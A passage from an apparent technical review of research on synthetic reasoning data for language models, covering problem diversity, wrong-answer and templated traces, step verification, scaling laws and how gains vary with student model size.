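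A 7-billion-parameter student trained on them averaged 75.3% over seven mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on data from the 671-billion-parameter R1, averaged 72.8%. The two students' data differed in much more than diversity, so this comparison is weak evidence about diversity's effect. Jung and colleagues also compared the loop with generation that used either no diversity method or personas. Students trained on data from these two alternatives stopped improving at between 50,000 and 100,000 examples. This is closer to a controlled test, but neither alternative went beyond 100,000 examples, so nobody knows how they would have done at a million.

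### Difficult problems and varied problems

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, compared the value of problem diversity with the value of difficulty. They started from the 7,500 training problems of MATH and had Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, write variations. The student, Gemma-2-9B, then tried each new problem 16 times. Its solve rate is the share of attempts that reach the intended answer, and the difficulty score is

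1 − solve rate, if the solve rate is between 0.1 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise.

They call this score "quality", but it measures only how hard the problem is for this student. Each of four versions of the method generated 320,000 problems and about 5 million solutions, for a total of over 20 million problem-solution pairs. Most of the problems were too hard for the student to solve even once. This left an average of about 80,000 problems and 500,000 successful solutions per version for training.

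Generating more diverse data did not produce better students. The simplest method always wrote variations on random problems from the original 7,500. The most elaborate method kept a growing collection of difficult generated problems, grouped by the skills they combined, and drew equally on every combination. Its training set covered about 3,000 skill combinations, compared with 2,000 for the simplest method, but it raised the MATH score from 38% to only 44%, while the simplest method raised it to 47%. The simplest method also did better on AIME, which was less familiar to the student.

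Havrilla and colleagues think broken problems are responsible. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve a sample of the problems, and found that the harder a problem was for the student, the more often Gemini's answer differed from the intended one. A collection that favours hard problems therefore accumulates broken ones, which then serve as examples for generating more.

Selecting from existing data worked better. Havrilla and colleagues took about 150,000 solvable problems from the simple version, each with one solution that reached the correct answer, and selected training sets of up to about 32,000 in different ways. Harder problems helped on MATH, where raising the average difficulty score from 0.2 to 0.8 added over 2.5 points. More diverse problems helped on AIME. With 96 attempts at each question and only one needed to succeed, the student scored 25% after training on a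 set chosen to cover as many skills as possible, against 19% with a random set. This advantage was not clear with fewer than 16 attempts, and six points on AIME may be only a handful of questions. Selecting for both difficulty and diversity worked best overall, reaching 45.5% on MATH with 32,000 examples, close to the 47% that had taken 500,000.

The difficult problems helped, which is a little surprising because more of them were wrong. One possible reason is that the training set contains only solutions that the student wrote itself and that reached the reference answer. A problem with a wrong reference answer is less likely to pass this filter, because the student would have to make the same mistake.

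### Several solutions to one problem

Most datasets give one solution per problem. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, suspected that this teaches a student a single way to approach each kind of problem. Their measure of path diversity compares two solutions step by step. A model first summarises each solution in three to five steps, and a second model turns each step into an embedding. For every step aᵢ of the shorter solution, the method finds the closest step bⱼ in the longer one, and then averages the distances:

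D = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)),

where m is the number of steps in the shorter solution and cos is the cosine similarity of the embeddings. A solution that restates another in more detail gets a score near 0, because every step of the short version has a match in the long one. The order of the steps has no effect.

The measure is imperfect. Ju and colleagues used it to pick the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems, and another model judged that the two used different strategies in 53% of cases, compared with 27% for random pairs and 40% for pairs chosen by embeddings of the whole text. Finding such pairs is hard partly because different strategies are rare. The source dataset had 16 traces per problem, but for 58% of the 1,600 problems that passed Ju and colleagues' screening, all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy.

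They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 examples, either 300 problems with one solution each or 100 problems with three very different solutions each. They scored the two resulting models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models were about equal at pass@1, but at pass@16 the one trained on three solutions per problem was ahead by an average of 2.8 points over three benchmarks, and by 5.0 points on AIME.

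It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the solutions rather than the problems. On the hardest MATH problems, training on 300 random problems with one solution each gave a pass@16 of 77.4%, and training on 100 random problems with three random solutions each gave 77.2%. Selecting diverse solutions to random problems gave 77.4%. Selecting problems that had diverse solutions, and then choosing among those solutions at random, gave 78.4%, and doing both gave 79.3%. So the choice of problems mattered more than the choice of solutions, perhaps because problems that allow several strategies are good training problems whichever solutions are used. These differences amount to a few problems each. The gap was larger after Ju and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning on old AIME questions. The student that had started with diverse solutions then solved 61.2% of the hardest MATH problems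 at the first attempt, and the other student solved 56.7%.

### When diverse data produces a narrow model

A diverse dataset does not guarantee that the student will reason in diverse ways. Models often lose coverage during training, so pass@k for large k falls while pass@1 rises. Pass@1 is a poor measure of coverage. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@64 of 50%, while a model that solves every problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. The second model is more useful to anyone who can check many attempts, and it is a better starting point for RLVR because it has some successes on every problem.

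Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, attribute the loss of coverage to traces that contain unexplained choices. They tested this on problems with two ten-step chains of simple sums. In a shortened example, d = 18, o = d + 19, m = d + 5 and k = o + 9, and the question asks for k. A forward solution computes o = 37 and then k = 46, without explaining why it starts with o and not m. A backward solution starts from k and replaces it with o + 9, then with d + 28, so it never has to choose.

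Students that learned from backward solutions soon reached and kept almost perfect pass@k for every k. For students that learned from forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell as training continued. By the end, they chose a chain confidently whether or not it was the right one. Starting the forward solution with a sentence that states which variables the target depends on, and hence which chain to follow, prevented this decline. With this sentence, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved every problem at least once in 32 attempts from the second pass through the data to the sixteenth. The share of problems solved at least once also fell during RLVR when the model had first learned from forward solutions, but not when it had learned from backward ones.

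Nguyen and colleagues then trained students on GSM8K problems, with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. They compared two versions of the training set with the same overall mixture. In one, each problem had a single solution in one style, and in the other, each problem had solutions in both styles. With one style per problem, the students became increasingly certain about which style to use for each question, and coverage (pass@k at large k) fell sharply. With both styles for every problem, the students continued to use both, and coverage fell only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same pattern.

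This result is consistent with the gains from diverse tasks and problems. A student model trained on more kinds of problem has no arbitrary choice to learn, because the problem itself determines which skills are relevant. But when a developer pools data from sources with different styles, the student has to predict which style goes with which problem from irrelevant details of the wording. Developers often build datasets this way, and a measure computed over the whole dataset would rate them as diverse.

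The lost strategies seem to remain in the model. Nguyen and colleagues recovered much of the coverage by forcing each attempt to start with a token drawn at random from the eight most likely ones. Raising the randomness of every token worked less well, especially for 8 to 32 attempts.

### Traces that end in the wrong answer

Most pipelines discard traces with wrong answers. Setlur and colleagues proposed using them in 2024, but as a contrast to correct ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model could learn from wrong traces just by copying them. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted these by whether the final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned small models on three kinds of trace: human-written solutions, generated solutions with correct answers and generated solutions with wrong answers.

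On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on 594 human solutions, 38% after training on 594 generated traces with correct answers, and 40% after training on 594 generated traces with wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, 58% and 59%, in the same order. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B scored 17%, 23% and 19%.

The wrong traces did better than the human ones, but training on human solutions gave no improvement over Gemma-2-2B without fine-tuning, which scored 17% on MATH with four worked examples in its prompt. Chandra and colleagues also report the highest test score that each student reached at any point in training, which inflates the results for every condition. On GSM8K, the wrong traces had a small lead over the correct ones, but their problems were probably harder, which may itself have helped. The wrong traces necessarily come from problems that the teacher sometimes fails, while the correct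 ones come from a random selection.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. The first is that a student learns more easily from generated text because it resembles what the student would write. Gemma-2-2B's initial training loss was 0.58 on wrong traces and 0.86 on human solutions. When Gemma-2-27B paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH rose from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30% to 37%, its best result with any dataset.

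The other explanation is that a wrong trace usually contains a lot of correct reasoning. In a sample of ten wrong traces by the 27-billion-parameter teacher, six had only minor problems, while four of ten traces with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed traces, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The trace first counts the programmes with both mathematics courses and correctly finds three. It then counts the programmes with Algebra and "another math course", picks only one more course from the other three, and gets three again. It does the same for Geometry and adds up to nine. This total is correct because a programme with only one mathematics course needs two of the other three courses, and there happen to be three ways to choose two as well.

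Some kinds of error in the training traces do lower students' scores. Chandra and colleagues had the teacher write deliberately bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with traces that reached correct answers. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% on MATH before training. After training, it scored 23% with no bad traces, 18% when a quarter were bad, 14% at a half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all of them were. Correctness also mattered a great deal on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Students scored 16% to 21% after training on wrong traces and 34% to 38% after training on right ones. In Countdown the exact sequence of operations is the solution, whereas a worked answer to a word problem can still be largely right after a small slip in one step.

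### Traces that only sound like reasoning

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, went further and tried to make traces read like those of a reasoning model. They noticed that successful traces from R1 are full of phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "What if". They wrote a prompt that told GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to work through set stages and use these phrases. Then they trained three students on about 18,000 traces from R1, and separately on 18,000 templated traces from GPT-4o. Both datasets included only traces with correct answers. Two more datasets served as controls: the templated traces altered to end in a wrong answer, and questions and answers with no trace. The table gives the scores on MATH 500, in per cent.

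| Student | Before training | R1 traces | Templated traces | Templated, wrong answers | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 36.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
| Ministral, 8B | 52.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 76.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |

The templated traces did nearly as well as R1's for the two smaller students, although R1 is a much stronger teacher. Lippmann and Yang conclude that much of what students gain from distillation is stylistic. They don't claim that style alone is enough, and they point out that the reasoning in the traces with wrong answers is still correct until the end.

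The table supports a narrower claim than the title makes. Making the answers wrong lowered the smaller students' scores by 16 and 14 points, so the content mattered too. Also, no control group learned from GPT-4o solutions without the template. The gain from templated traces could therefore come from the phrases, the correct working between them, or the longer answers that all the students learned to write.

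### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Checking the steps of a trace may still be useful, even though students tolerated many errors in the experiments by Chandra and colleagues. Those experiments used traces from a teacher much stronger than the student and trained the student only once. Errors may be more harmful when a model learns repeatedly from its own traces.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K. In each of five rounds the model wrote eight solutions to every training problem, a filter chose which to keep, and the model trained on those. The strictest filter required a correct final answer and three further checks:

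- SymPy, the algebra program, recomputed every sum that it could find in the trace, and at least 80% had to be right.
- A quantity could not change sharply between distant steps without explanation.
- Counts had to be whole numbers and not negative.

In the first round, 46,836 of the roughly 59,800 solutions had correct answers, but the filter's other checks rejected about 34% of these, leaving 30,983. One trace contains the error 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45.

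Zhang calls the rejected solutions lucky guesses, but that is probably too strong. The consistency check matches strings of text, so it can reject a trace with "there are 12 apples" about one basket and, later, "there are 30 apples" about another. It can also reject a trace in which the model corrects its own mistake. But the checks miss logical errors that involve no bad arithmetic, and would probably pass the tangent solution. The 34% is the share of solutions that fail these checks, and the true share of flawed solutions could be higher or lower.

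The checks still helped. The model started at 80.5% on the GSM8K test and reached 91.0% after five rounds with the strict filter. With the answer check alone, it peaked at 86.6% in the third round and ended at 85.8%. With no filter, it fell to 73.2%. On MATH 500, which was not used in training, the strict filter led by 51.2% to 46.2%. A model that trains on its own output gets new information only through the filter, which may be why the filter matters more here than in distillation from a stronger teacher.

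In RLVR, the answer key acts as the filter, and He and colleagues measured how a poor key affects performance. Their model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard when Claude had written a program to check answers, 74.9% when Claude had written code to compute them, and 68.8% when Claude had worked out the reference answers by reasoning in words. On a harder version of the benchmark, the three scores were almost equal, at 14% to 15%, but that test could hardly have shown a difference because always giving the most common answer scores 13.1%.

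### What a student takes from a trace besides valid steps

Students evidently learn something from traces whose conclusions are wrong, including the habit of writing out their work at length and checking it. Nguyen and colleagues found that this habit can depend on a single word in students that DeepSeek had distilled from a mixture of long, self-checking traces and short, direct ones. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, the 8-billion-parameter student answered 116. When they made it start with "Okay", it wrote a much longer trace, checked the sum in two ways and got the correct answer, 146. The student was able to check its work but did not do so by default. The habit can also lead to wrong answers. Asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter student answered Athens when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", its reasoning led it to answer Thessaloniki.

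A student can also learn from a flawed trace how to set up a problem, which strategy to try first and how to present an answer, because the trace can get all of these right and still contain later mistakes. The student can learn these things without noticing which steps are wrong, and it can score higher on final answers while copying the bad steps along with the good ones.

Most of these findings come from student models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, including the loss of coverage, the gains from wrong-answer traces, the benefit of several solutions per problem and the comparison of 400 environments with 25. Zhang's five rounds used a single 4-billion-parameter model. The correlation between G-Vendi and test scores comes mainly from a 1-billion-parameter student, although Jung and colleagues found the same trend in a smaller test with students of up to 8 billion parameters.

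Only Lippmann and Yang trained a larger student, with 32 billion parameters, and the style of the traces helped it less. Templated traces with wrong answers raised its score by only 1.4 points over training with no traces, compared with 7.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter student. The larger student already solved three quarters of the problems before training, so it had less room to improve. One model is not enough to separate the effect of size from the effect of a high starting score.

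## How much models of different sizes gain

Whether a small or a large model gains more from training can depend on the measure. Suppose training raises a small model's test score from 30% to 45% and a large model's from 80% to 85%. The small model gains more percentage points, 15 compared with 5. But the large model's error rate falls from 20% to 15%, a 25% reduction, while the small model's falls from 70% to 55%, a 21% reduction.

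If a score rises from a to b, the gain in points is b − a, and the share of errors removed is (b − a) / (1 − a). Some researchers divide the gain by the starting score instead, which gives 50% for the small model and 6% for the large one. That measure makes almost any improvement look big in a model that starts near zero.

Points are the natural measure for someone with 100 problems to solve, because each point is one more right answer. The share of errors removed is more informative when a model solves a long chain of problems and one mistake spoils the rest. The large model's average run between mistakes grew by a third, from 5 problems to 6.7, and the small model's grew by 27%.

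The choice of measure can greatly change how much model size seems to matter. After training on R1's traces, Lippmann and Yang's student models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters gained 32.0, 25.4 and 12.2 points on MATH 500. The gain in points fell steeply with size, but the share of errors removed was nearly the same for all three, between 50% and 54%.

### A scaling law for generated problems

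Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, varied the amount of data as well as the size of the student. They needed millions of different problems, so their method, SynthLLM, starts from web pages and not from a set like GSM8K. A classifier picked out about 520,000 mathematical documents from a large collection of educational web text. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, then wrote questions in three ways:

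- It copied out any questions that a document contained and added new ones on the same content.
- It listed the topics and concepts in a document, then wrote questions that combined a few of them at random.
- It combined concepts from different documents. A program linked concepts that occur in the same document, followed the links at random to collect a set of related concepts, and found the two documents that best matched the set. Mistral Large wrote questions from the concepts and both documents.

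Qwen2.5-Math-72B wrote the solutions, and Qin and colleagues did not check the answers. This gave them 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on subsets of increasing size, from 100,000 examples up to the whole set, and fitted a curve to each model's error rate on MATH. The formula, which they call the rectified scaling law, is

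L(D) = B / (Dₗ + D^β) + E.

- D is the number of tokens of synthetic data, and L(D) is the error rate after training on them.
- E is the floor, the error that remains however much data the model gets. It depends on both the model and the data.
- β sets how fast the error falls as the data grows.
- Dₗ is the "pre-learned data size", a credit for what the model already knew about mathematics before this training.
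- B sets the scale of the error that data can remove.

With no synthetic data (D = 0), the law gives an error of B/Dₗ + E. An ordinary power law has no Dₗ, so it predicts an infinite error at D = 0, which can't be right for a model that already solves some of the problems. The power law also fitted the 3-billion-parameter model's results badly. The 8-billion-parameter model has the lowest B/Dₗ of the three models, 56.3, so its predicted error starts 56.3 points above its floor, E.

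Once D^β is much larger than Dₗ, doubling the data divides the error above the floor by 2^β. The 1-billion-parameter model has a β of 0.34, so each doubling removes about a fifth of that error, and halving the error takes nearly eight times as much data. The two larger models share a higher β, so their errors fall faster. Qin and colleagues conclude that extra synthetic data helps the smallest model less.

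The measured scores on MATH, in per cent, partly support this. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Student | 3.2 million examples | 7.4 million examples | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 32.9 | 37.4 | 4.5 | 7% |
| Llama, 3B | 54.3 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 12% |
| Llama, 8B | 66.1 | 71.3 | 5.2 | 15% |

The three models gained about the same number of points from the extra data. Larger models gained more only when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed.

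Qin and colleagues fitted the curves without the results for the full dataset, and the curves for the two larger models predicted those results accurately. Extending the curves much further, they estimate that gains diminish after about 300 billion tokens, and that the 8-billion-parameter model approaches its best performance at 1 trillion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model at 4 trillion.

Those forecasts deserve much less trust than the fit. Four trillion tokens is almost 900 times the largest training dataset used in this study, while the successful test covered little more than one doubling of the data. The curves also put the smaller model ahead of the larger one at 1 trillion tokens, 83.1% to 82.6%, although it was 11 points behind at 4.5 billion. Small errors in the two estimates of E would be enough to produce this reversal.

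The floor also depends on the kind of data. Lippmann and Yang's 8-billion-parameter student reached 78.2% on MATH 500 with about 18,000 long traces from R1. On its curve, the 8-billion-parameter Llama needs roughly 50 billion tokens of SynthLLM's much shorter solutions to reach a similar score. The two students started from different models and took slightly different tests, but such a wide gap suggests that the kind of trace matters more than the amount of data.

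### More solutions to the same problems

Some evidence from programming suggests that larger models stop gaining sooner. For *OpenCodeReasoning-II*, Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) collected 34,125 competition problems and had R1 write 1.4 million solutions in Python and 1.17 million in C++. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tested them on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest questions.

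Ahmad had earlier trained the same three sizes on a dataset of 737,000 examples. On the Python version of the test, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51.3% with the old data to 55.2% with the new. The 14-billion-parameter model stayed at 59.4%, and the 32-billion-parameter model went from 61.7% to 62.1%. Here the smallest model gained most both in percentage points and in the share of remaining errors removed, which was 8% for the smallest model and 1% for the largest. Besides being larger, the new data included C++ and critiques of solutions. But when Ahmad and colleagues varied only the number of Python examples, from 25,000 to 1.4 million, more data again improved only the 7-billion-parameter model substantially.

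One reason is that the larger students had nearly caught up with their teacher. R1 scores 65.6% on this test, 3.5 points more than the 32-billion-parameter student and over 10 points more than the 7-billion-parameter student. Another is that the extra data contained few new ideas. There are 1.4 million Python solutions to about 34,000 problems, an average of 41 per problem, and a model that has learned from 20 solutions to a problem gains little from the rest.

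The same study shows that large models still learn a lot from a new kind of data. After training on the Python solutions alone, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.0% on C++ problems. Adding 1.1 million C++ solutions raised that to 59.4%. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 1.7% to 51.9%.

The early plateau isn't universal either. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) again used R1 as the teacher, but on general reasoning questions. Students with 7 and 8 billion parameters were still improving at 500,000 examples. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters also kept improving on all four tests as the data grew beyond 1,000 examples, and it beat the student DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into the same Llama model with more data. Students probably stop learning from a fixed pool of contest problems sooner than from a broad set of questions.

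### When the largest student is also the teacher

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) generated software bugs by removing the body of a function from a working program and having Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite it from the surrounding code. They kept the rewritten versions that failed at least one of the program's tests. The same model then tried to repair these bugs, searching and editing the code step by step, and the researchers kept the attempts that passed all the tests.

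They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 1,027 of these successful repair traces. For each model before and after training, the table gives the percentage of real bugs fixed in two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Lite (300 bugs) and BugsInPy (317 bugs), and the percentage of SWE-Bench Lite attempts that left the code unchanged.

| Student | SWE-Bench Lite | BugsInPy | No change submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
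| 7B | 4.7 → 8.0 | 6.0 → 13.6 | 68.7 → 33.0 |
| 14B | 11.0 → 11.7 | 11.7 → 17.7 | 33.3 → 25.7 |
| 32B | 17.3 → 17.0 | 23.3 → 24.0 | 17.3 → 15.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter model gained nothing, and Pham and colleagues point out that it had written the traces. Training a model on its own successes can make it more consistent but can't teach it a repair it never makes. The smaller students learned from a stronger model.

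On SWE-Bench Lite, the smallest model fixed 14 bugs before training and 24 afterwards. Much of this gain came from submitting repairs more often, while the share of submitted repairs that worked fell from 15% to 12%. On BugsInPy that share rose from 15% to 19%, so there the model also got better at repairing bugs.

The 14-billion-parameter model's small gain on SWE-Bench Lite doesn't mean it had reached a limit, because it fixed 15.3% of the benchmark's bugs when Pham and colleagues drew on their full set of 9,459 bugs. Comparing sizes at about a thousand traces partly measures how much data each size needs before it starts to improve.

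Other models have improved a good deal by training on their own solutions. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) had each model write ten solutions to every GSM8K training problem, discarded those with wrong answers, and fine-tuned the model on a sample of the rest, with one solution per problem. The fine-tuned model then wrote new solutions for the next round. The table shows the models' scores on 500 test problems, in per cent, with both measures of gain added.

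| Model | Training examples | Before | After | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 2,000, one round | 18.2 | 20.8 | 2.6 | 3% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2,000 in each of four rounds | 41.9 | 57.6 | 15.7 | 27% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 2,000 in each of three rounds | 66.4 | 82.4 | 16.0 | 48% |
| Llama, 70B | 6,000, one round | 78.6 | 91.5 | 12.9 | 60% |

The two Gemma models gained almost the same number of points, but the larger one removed nearly twice the share of its errors. Most of the gain came in the first round, which took the smaller Gemma to 52.5% and the larger to 81.1%. The amount of data mattered little after that. With one round of its own solutions, the smaller model scored 50.6% after 1,000 examples, 54.8% after 4,000 and 51.6% after 6,000, but these differences are close to noise on 500 problems.

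The 70-billion-parameter model's gain is harder to explain as an improvement in mathematics, and the marking is a likely cause. Costello and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, including its format. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 18.2% on GSM8K before extra training under their marking, but 47.2% in Qin and colleagues' evaluation, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 94.5%. Strict marking therefore seems to have lowered the starting scores a lot. A large model that already solves grade-school problems can gain a lot by quickly learning the expected answer format. The 1-billion-parameter model made many mistakes in both mathematics and format, and improved little.

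### Long traces and very small students

Small students have the most room to improve and are furthest from their teachers, but they are also the most likely to be harmed by long reasoning traces. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered every training question both with and without a long trace, so the two versions of the training data differed only in whether the student saw the reasoning. There were two corpora, one with 1.3 million general examples and one with 300,000 mathematics examples. Three other models judged only the final answers.

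The table compares students that learned from short answers with students that learned from traces. The figures are percentages and cover only open-answer questions, not multiple choice.

| Student | General corpus, tested on mathematics | Mathematics corpus, tested on mathematics | Mathematics corpus, tested on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 → 22.4 | 14.5 → 9.2 | 31.8 → 8.2 |
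| 1.5B | 24.1 → 43.7 | 36.5 → 39.7 | 50.8 → 38.3 |
| 3B | 39.9 → 55.4 | 45.5 → 57.5 | 59.8 → 48.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 → 66.3 | 59.6 → 73.6 | 66.5 → 60.4 |
| 14B | 53.6 → 74.7 | 66.3 → 81.3 | 70.8 → 69.2 |

With the general corpus, traces improved every student's mathematics score. Students with 1.5 billion or more parameters gained between 15 and 21 points, with no clear trend by size. The share of errors removed rose with size, from 6% for the smallest student to 26% for the next two, 39% at 7 billion parameters and 45% at 14 billion. On general questions with open answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter student gained the most points (23.5) and the largest student the fewest (8.1).

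Training on traces from the mathematics corpus made the smallest student worse at mathematics and reduced its general ability much more. Larger students lost steadily less general ability. Boizard and colleagues attribute the damage to the long format rather than the subject, because students of the same size did well when trained on short answers to the same mathematical questions.

A rough calculation shows why long traces might hurt. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes five steps without error 90% of the time and fifty steps 36% of the time. Long traces therefore require a model that makes fewer errors or one that detects and corrects them. SFT trains a student to imitate the teacher's text, including its length, and a very small student may learn to write long traces well before it can carry out the steps.

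Boizard and colleagues' measurements of trace length fit this account. At every model size, traces with wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those with right answers, and the ratio was largest for the smallest student. The researchers read the traces and found that smaller students often explored dead ends or restated the problem. Cutting off overly long traces saved computation but lowered accuracy enough to cancel the benefit.

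Training on traces also takes more computation, because the traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the short answers. A developer could use the same computation to train a larger student on short answers. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers did about as well on open mathematical questions as a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on traces (45.0% against 43.7%), and training it took 1.6 times less computation. Boizard and colleagues found traces worth the extra computation only for questions with open answers and students of about 7 billion parameters or more. For a developer who must fit a model on a phone, though, memory may matter more than training computation.

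### Data that suits the student

Developers can reduce these problems by choosing when to use each kind of data in training. Boizard and colleagues trained students on short answers first and on traces afterwards. When only the last 25% of the examples were traces, students still got most of the gain from a full set of traces, except for the two smallest students on general multiple-choice questions. When the two kinds of example were shuffled together and less than half were traces, students improved at mathematics but still gave short answers. Above half, they wrote long traces for everything.

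Questions can also be tailored to the student model. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 write questions and tested each one on the student, Qwen3.5-4B, and on a much stronger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. For computer-science papers, they kept a question only if the strong model scored at least 65% on average, the student scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. Otherwise they gave Kimi feedback and had it try again, which took between six and seven rounds on average.

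Without this loop, the computer-science questions were too easy, with the student scoring 0.68 and the strong model 0.70. The legal questions were too hard. The student averaged only 0.16 and many of its attempts scored zero, which leaves reinforcement learning little to learn from. For the legal questions, Kulikov and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that looked for a useful spread of scores, and the student's average rose to 0.28.

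After reinforcement learning on the adapted legal questions, the student scored 0.441 on a separate legal benchmark, compared with 0.377 after training on the unadapted ones and 0.280 before either kind of training. The 397-billion-parameter model scored 0.404 without this training. The adapted computer-science questions also helped more than the unadapted ones, even on a test made of unadapted questions. The study trained only one size of student, so it can't show how the benefit varies with size, but it implies that questions need to be selected separately for each size. A question that is just hard enough for a 4-billion-parameter model may be trivial for a larger one.

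A third option is to give the student traces closer to what it would write itself, for example by having a model rewrite human solutions. Chandra and colleagues link this closeness to the advantage of model-written solutions over human ones. They found the same advantage in writing code for all three students they tested.

The student's own correct solutions match it most closely. Costello and colleagues' smaller Gemma, trained on 2,000 examples, scored 52.5% with its own solutions and 54.0% with those of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. With 4,000 examples, it scored 54.8% with its own solutions and 53.1% with the larger model's. So on grade-school problems, the larger teacher's solutions had little advantage over the student's own once the wrong answers were removed.

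This works only where the student already has some correct solutions to copy. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the smaller Gemma went from 0.9% to 1.14% after four rounds, while the larger one went from 5.1% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning without a teacher has the same limitation. Boizard and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that a model distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, while its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning alone averaged 58.45. In a similar comparison by Mistral, with a 24-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91 respectively. These results show that a strong teacher's traces still help where a student's own attempts fall short, though two comparisons from different companies can't establish a trend.

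### What the gain consists of

A model can score higher because it reasons better, presents its answers properly, or finishes within the token limit. Kulikov and colleagues separated some of these effects using mathematics and physics problems. Their 4-billion-parameter student could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer but still ran out of space on 23.8% of held-out problems. After reinforcement learning on about 9,000 adapted problems, it ran out on 4.1%, and its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.9%.

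For the harder part of the test, Kulikov and colleagues compared 6,528 pairs of answers, one from before training and one from after. In 945 pairs, the old answer was wrong and the new one was right. In 518 of these (55%), only the old answer hit the length limit, and in 388 (41%), neither did. They conclude that about half of the improvement came from using tokens more efficiently.

That estimate covers only the answers that improved. Accuracy on these problems rose by 4.8 points, or about 316 answers, so about 630 answers must have gone from right to wrong. The model samples its answers at random, and many of the changes in both directions are probably luck. It is also hard to separate gains from finishing within the limit from gains in reasoning. A model that finds the right approach sooner will finish sooner, so an answer that now fits within the limit may be correct because the reasoning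 improved.

Still, the length limit affects comparisons between sizes. Boizard and colleagues' smallest students wrote the longest wrong traces relative to their right ones, so a tight limit would penalise them most, and training that shortens traces would seem to help them most. Large models benefit too, since much of what Lu and colleagues' gpt-oss-120b learned was to finish sooner.

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters by RLVR on MATH and sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems. GPT-4.1-mini reduced each reference solution to a list of essential steps, usually three or four, without the calculations. It then graded the models' solutions on plan and execution. The plan grade is the share of a model's solutions that include all the essential steps, and the execution grade is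 the share of the solutions with all the steps that also carry them out correctly.

Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. The small models differed from the large one mainly in execution, which improved steeply with size. RLVR improved execution at all three sizes and had a smaller effect on planning. It reduced basic logic errors and elementary mistakes, such as claiming that a triangle has six sides, but not errors in high-school mathematics.

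RLVR also made the models more consistent. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of solving one problem depended heavily on whether it happened to write "unit" or "block", which meant the same thing in that problem. RLVR also made success depend less on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's word choices.

The model gained most on problems it could already solve some of the time. Its success rate rose by about 45 percentage points on training problems it had solved in 40% of attempts. On test problems, the largest gain was about 35 points, for those with a starting rate of about 60%. Problems it had never solved stayed unsolved, and the number of test problems solved at least once in 64 attempts hardly changed. The arithmetic of RLVR would predict this pattern.

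Qin, Park and colleagues' result may depend on the difficulty of the problems. High-school problems mostly have one standard approach, and the researchers expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions. A model also did the grading, although they report that its grades agreed closely with human judgement on the examples they inspected. In an artificial puzzle built to imitate problem solving, reinforcement learning did help the model solve new problems when they removed misleading cues, reduced the number of possible moves or supplied four times as much training data. So the limit the small models reached may come partly from the data.

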